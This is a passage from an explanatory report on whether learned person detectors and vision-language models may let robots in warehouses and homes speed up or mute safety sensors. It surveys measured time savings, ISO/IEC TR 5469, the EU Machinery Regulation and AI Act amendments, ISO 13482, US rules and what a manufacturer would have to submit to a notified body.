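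Published measurements come from research groups and show smaller gains. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which a depth camera tracked a worker sorting objects with a robot. The protective zones around both changed size with their speeds, and the task took 10% less time. Bricher and Müller's best result was a 15% shorter cycle. Both systems tracked a worker who was present, so the gains came from measuring the distance to the worker more precisely, not from establishing that the room was empty.

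The 2-metre reduction that Himmelsbach and colleagues calculated saves time only when an AGV passes through those 2 metres while the arm would otherwise be moving fast. In a factory where this happens twice an hour, the benefit would be tiny.

The forklift could gain more, because its sensors slow it down on every trip into the trailer. If it spends 40% of each loading cycle inside and muting the sensors halves that time, the cycle becomes 20% shorter. If workers or false alarms keep the sensors active on a quarter of the trips, the average saving falls to 15%. These figures are invented, but KION could measure the real ones in its live-warehouse trial, along with how often the detector misses a worker.

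## What standards and law require

The trailer-loading design's safety concept has been inspected, but a company that sells such a system must also show that the finished machine complies with the law. The law mostly sets goals, such as keeping a machine from starting while someone is in danger, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. Under certain conditions, the European Union's machinery rules would allow a robot to speed up when a learned model judges that no one is present. Most of the standards that could explain how to meet those conditions don't cover learned models, and a few forbid AI in safety functions.

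### Sorting AI by its role

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. The report gives designers information but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim compliance with it. Its example classification scheme first sorts AI into usage levels, based on the AI's role in the safety function. The table applies these levels to the kitchen robot.

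| What the model does | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Sets the speed limit, or mutes a sensor | A1: part of the safety system, with automated decisions |
| Checks the camera for faults, without deciding the speed | A2: part of the safety system, without automated decisions |
| Helps engineers develop the safety function | B1 or B2: used only during development |
| Slows the robot below a speed that is already safe | C: outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it |
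| Chooses which cup to put away first | D: no effect on the safety function |

Mode selection belongs at level A1 because the model's failure is critical for the child behind the counter, who never crosses the doorway. A manufacturer might prefer level C. The report's example of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a model that selects fast mode does change how often the sensor at the kitchen door has to stop the arm. But level C is meant for AI whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable.

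The scheme also has three technology classes, based on how far engineers can assure the AI. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no such methods were known when the report came out. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but according to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III.

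A person detector that monitors one warehouse aisle through fixed cameras could reasonably be placed in Class II, because its task is narrow and the developer can choose the training images and test each situation separately. A general VLM looks more like Class III today, because the robot's maker usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on and can't test every wording of the question. Using a VLM's judgment that no one is present to raise the robot's speed would then be A1 and Class III, a combination for which the report offers no method.

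It has none for Class III at level C either. A designer may still let a VLM slow the robot down, but shouldn't rely on this when calculating the risk. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class.

The scheme also assumes that a model at levels A1 to C learns only during development, so it would not cover a model that kept learning in the owner's kitchen.

### The successor, and what cars can lend

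A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024). According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI and includes details on machine learning. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that keep an AI-controlled machine safe. A conventional safety function would suit the kitchen robot better, because a certified sensor could then limit what the model can make the robot do.

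A technical specification of this kind would give assessors a common method, but it would not by itself have the legal effect of a European harmonised standard, which lets manufacturers that follow it presume that their products meet the legal requirements it covers.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which is for road vehicles, has a section on applying ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety series, to the development of AI systems. ISO 26262 covers faults, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm caused by the limits of a system that is working as designed. TR 5469 notes that ISO 21448 has an annex on machine learning.

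This distinction is the most useful part of the car documents for machinery, because a learned model can miss someone without any fault. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers specifying, checking and maintaining the data sets throughout the product's life. But the car documents can't be used to set a tolerable miss rate for a kitchen, and following them doesn't create a presumption that a machine is lawful.

### The Machinery Regulation

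The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its definition of a safety component includes software, and it allows protective devices, not only fences, to guard people against the moving parts that do a machine's work.

One requirement closely related to the empty-room question covers starting a machine. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to leave or to stop it from starting. A warning does little to protect a baby or a heavy sleeper, so a home robot would need one of the first two measures.

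A machine in automatic mode may also start, restart or change its operating conditions without human intervention, provided that this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. An automatic switch from slow to fast is therefore lawful in principle. The condition is absolute, but every learned model will sometimes miss someone. However, where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires only that the design approach it as far as possible, and it doesn't specify what miss rate is close enough.

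Muting is harder to justify. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", and a muted scanner does neither. If the manufacturer argues that the cameras and model now serve as the protective device, the cameras and model have to meet the requirements for one. A separate provision covers operation with a protective device disabled. It requires, among other things, that hazardous movements happen only while someone holds down a control, or that other measures create a safe zone for the person working there. This provision seems to have been written for technicians, and when a robot mutes its own scanner in an empty kitchen, nobody is there to hold the control.

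Under other provisions, a lost network connection must not create a hazard, so a robot that relies on a cloud VLM has to slow down when the answers stop. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A manufacturer would find it very hard to meet these requirements with a cloud service that changes its model without notice.

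### Who has to check it

For most machines, the manufacturer assesses compliance itself. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organization authorized by a member state. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they use machine learning.

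According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers can declare compliance for Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they too need a notified body. The Commission is reviewing around 670 existing standards for use under the regulation and will restrict them where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as AI safety. In August, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standard under the regulation yet dealt with AI. A learned person detector sold as a separate device would therefore need a notified body under either part, at least for now.

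A model that the robot's maker builds in would seem to fall outside the Part B entry for person-detecting devices. The regulation counts those devices as safety components, which are by definition sold independently. The built-in model would then need outside assessment only if it counts as self-evolving.

| | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a person-detecting device | Notified body | Notified body, until harmonised standards cover it fully |
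| Built into the robot by its maker | Notified body, for the built-in system | Possibly no outside assessment |

### Does a frozen model evolve?

Nearly all the models discussed for this job are frozen, meaning their parameters don't change after training. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and the term can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, a system's behaviour is self-evolving only if it keeps changing after the system leaves the factory. The wording of the European Union's regulation favours this reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which makes little sense for a model that can't change. One of its recitals also describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine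 learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every learned model were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing.

On the broad reading, a trained model has already evolved, and its behaviour is hard to predict whether or not it keeps learning. Cristal Standards (2025) argues for this reading, pointing out that most models learn before deployment and then stay fixed. The article advertises compliance services, so its publisher gains if more products need them, but the argument has support elsewhere. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which introduced the proposal, raised the concern that manufacturers might not be able to fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. Assessing those risks is at least as hard for a frozen VLM as for a small model that keeps learning.

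The regulation also forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Few safety functions could keep learning under that rule, so on the narrow reading the entries in Part A would cover hardly any products.

A court would have to choose between the narrow reading, which fits the rule's wording better, and the broad reading, which fits its purpose. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading risks selling a robot without a certificate it needed.

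Official guidance hasn't settled the matter. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the regulation. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which drafts the guide, assigned AI-powered safety functions to a subgroup of 41 members, with first texts due by 12 January 2026. In April 2026, the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" among the subgroup's members, whose leader had drafted a base text for further comment. By November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October the editorial group had still not fully approved the AI draft.

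The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) recommends that when a self-evolving system is built into a machine, the notified body should assess only that system and not the whole machine. This keeps the work manageable, but whether the model misses a person depends partly on where the cameras are and what blocks their view. A notified body that looked only at the software would not discover that the counter hides the child from the cameras.

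### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk, which can include safety components of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed both the definition of a safety component and how the Act applies to machinery.

Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the recitals, a system intended solely for convenience or performance optimization does not fulfil a safety function. Even if a manufacturer accurately described the absence judgment as a time-saving feature, the second half of the definition would still apply, because a wrong judgment lets the arm move fast near a person. The European Parliament's *Simplification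 of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise exempts performance features only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

The AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI in products now start on 2 August 2028. Most of them will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by the same date. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

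The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without these additions for about eighteen months from January 2027. Its general requirements for control systems will still cover a learned model, but they don't specify what its training data should contain or how accurate the model has to be.

The dispute over frozen models may also affect whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product must also undergo third-party assessment. If a frozen model built into a robot does not need assessment by a notified body, it might also fall outside those requirements, which would be odd for a component that determines whether an arm may move at full speed.

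The amendments also provide for testing high-risk AI in machinery under real-world conditions. This could help a manufacturer use shadow mode to collect the occupied-room trials it needs.

### Robots in homes and on legs

The kitchen robot may not fall under the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if the European rules for low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It is debatable whether a mobile robot with an arm is a household appliance, since it does housework but can move around and hit people in ways that a dishwasher can't. If it is one, its maker can generally assess its safety without a notified body, so a robot that works among toddlers could face less outside scrutiny than one that works among trained adults.

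The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, the category that best fits the kitchen robot. It allows a robot to protect people by detecting them and slowing down or stopping, and it requires designers to keep wrong autonomous decisions from causing unacceptable risk. The standard therefore permits a robot to rely on a model's judgment that a room is empty if designers meet that requirement, but it gives no method for establishing how often a learned model is wrong. The 2014 edition also left fuller numerical data for children, elderly people and pregnant women to later editions. ISO's revision extends the scope to service robots in general. Unless it also supplies force limits for children and a way to assess learned perception, manufacturers will have to justify their own limits and assessment methods.

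For legged robots, ISO began work on a standard, ISO 25785-1, which was a working draft in 2025. It covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, so it would apply to a humanoid in a warehouse but not to one in a kitchen.

### The United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the notified body, and a company can sell a robot without federal approval. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on its general machine-guarding rules and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218 and is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

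Manufacturers of household products must report defects that could seriously injure people, and the government can seek a recall. None of these rules forbids relying on an AI model's judgment that a room is empty, or sets conditions for it. A manufacturer would probably not have to defend how often its model misses a person until after an injury, when an inspector or a court asked.

### What a manufacturer would have to submit

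A company that wants a European notified body to accept a VLM that lets a warehouse robot speed up could use one of three procedures named in the notified bodies' recommendations: examination of a representative type, full quality assurance for the company's development and production, or verification of a single unit. A type certificate lasts at most five years. Unit verification could suit one large installation with fixed cameras, because the assessor would be judging a known building.

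The file would begin with a risk assessment that states who might be in the space and how they might misuse the robot, such as by hanging a coat over a camera. It would define the safety function and the performance level it needs, and use the distance formula to show how old an answer may be. The company would then have to demonstrate that the robot slows down after a fault, whether a frozen image, a late answer or a lost connection. Engineers know how to do all of this, and a VLM makes it only slightly harder.

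The company would also have to commit to an exact model, prompt, threshold and compression, and explain how it will test any change. This is easier with a model on its own computers than with a cloud service.

The assessor would then want evidence of how often the model misses people in each situation, including when they are crouching, lying down or partly covered, from trials that are independent of one another and of the training data. This evidence would be the weakest part of the file today. A convincing test could take millions of trials with a person in the room, and no published VLM test of furnished rooms has close to that many. The company could not fully describe the training data unless it had built the model itself. The assessor would also have no harmonised standard for deciding whether the measured miss rates were low enough.

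The other weak point is that the cameras can't see some people, and more testing of the model would not fix that. The company would need to map every place where a person could be hidden and provide a second safeguard or a permanent slow mode for each one. There might be few such places in a warehouse aisle with open racks and cameras on both sides, but in a home the owner can create new ones just by moving a sofa.
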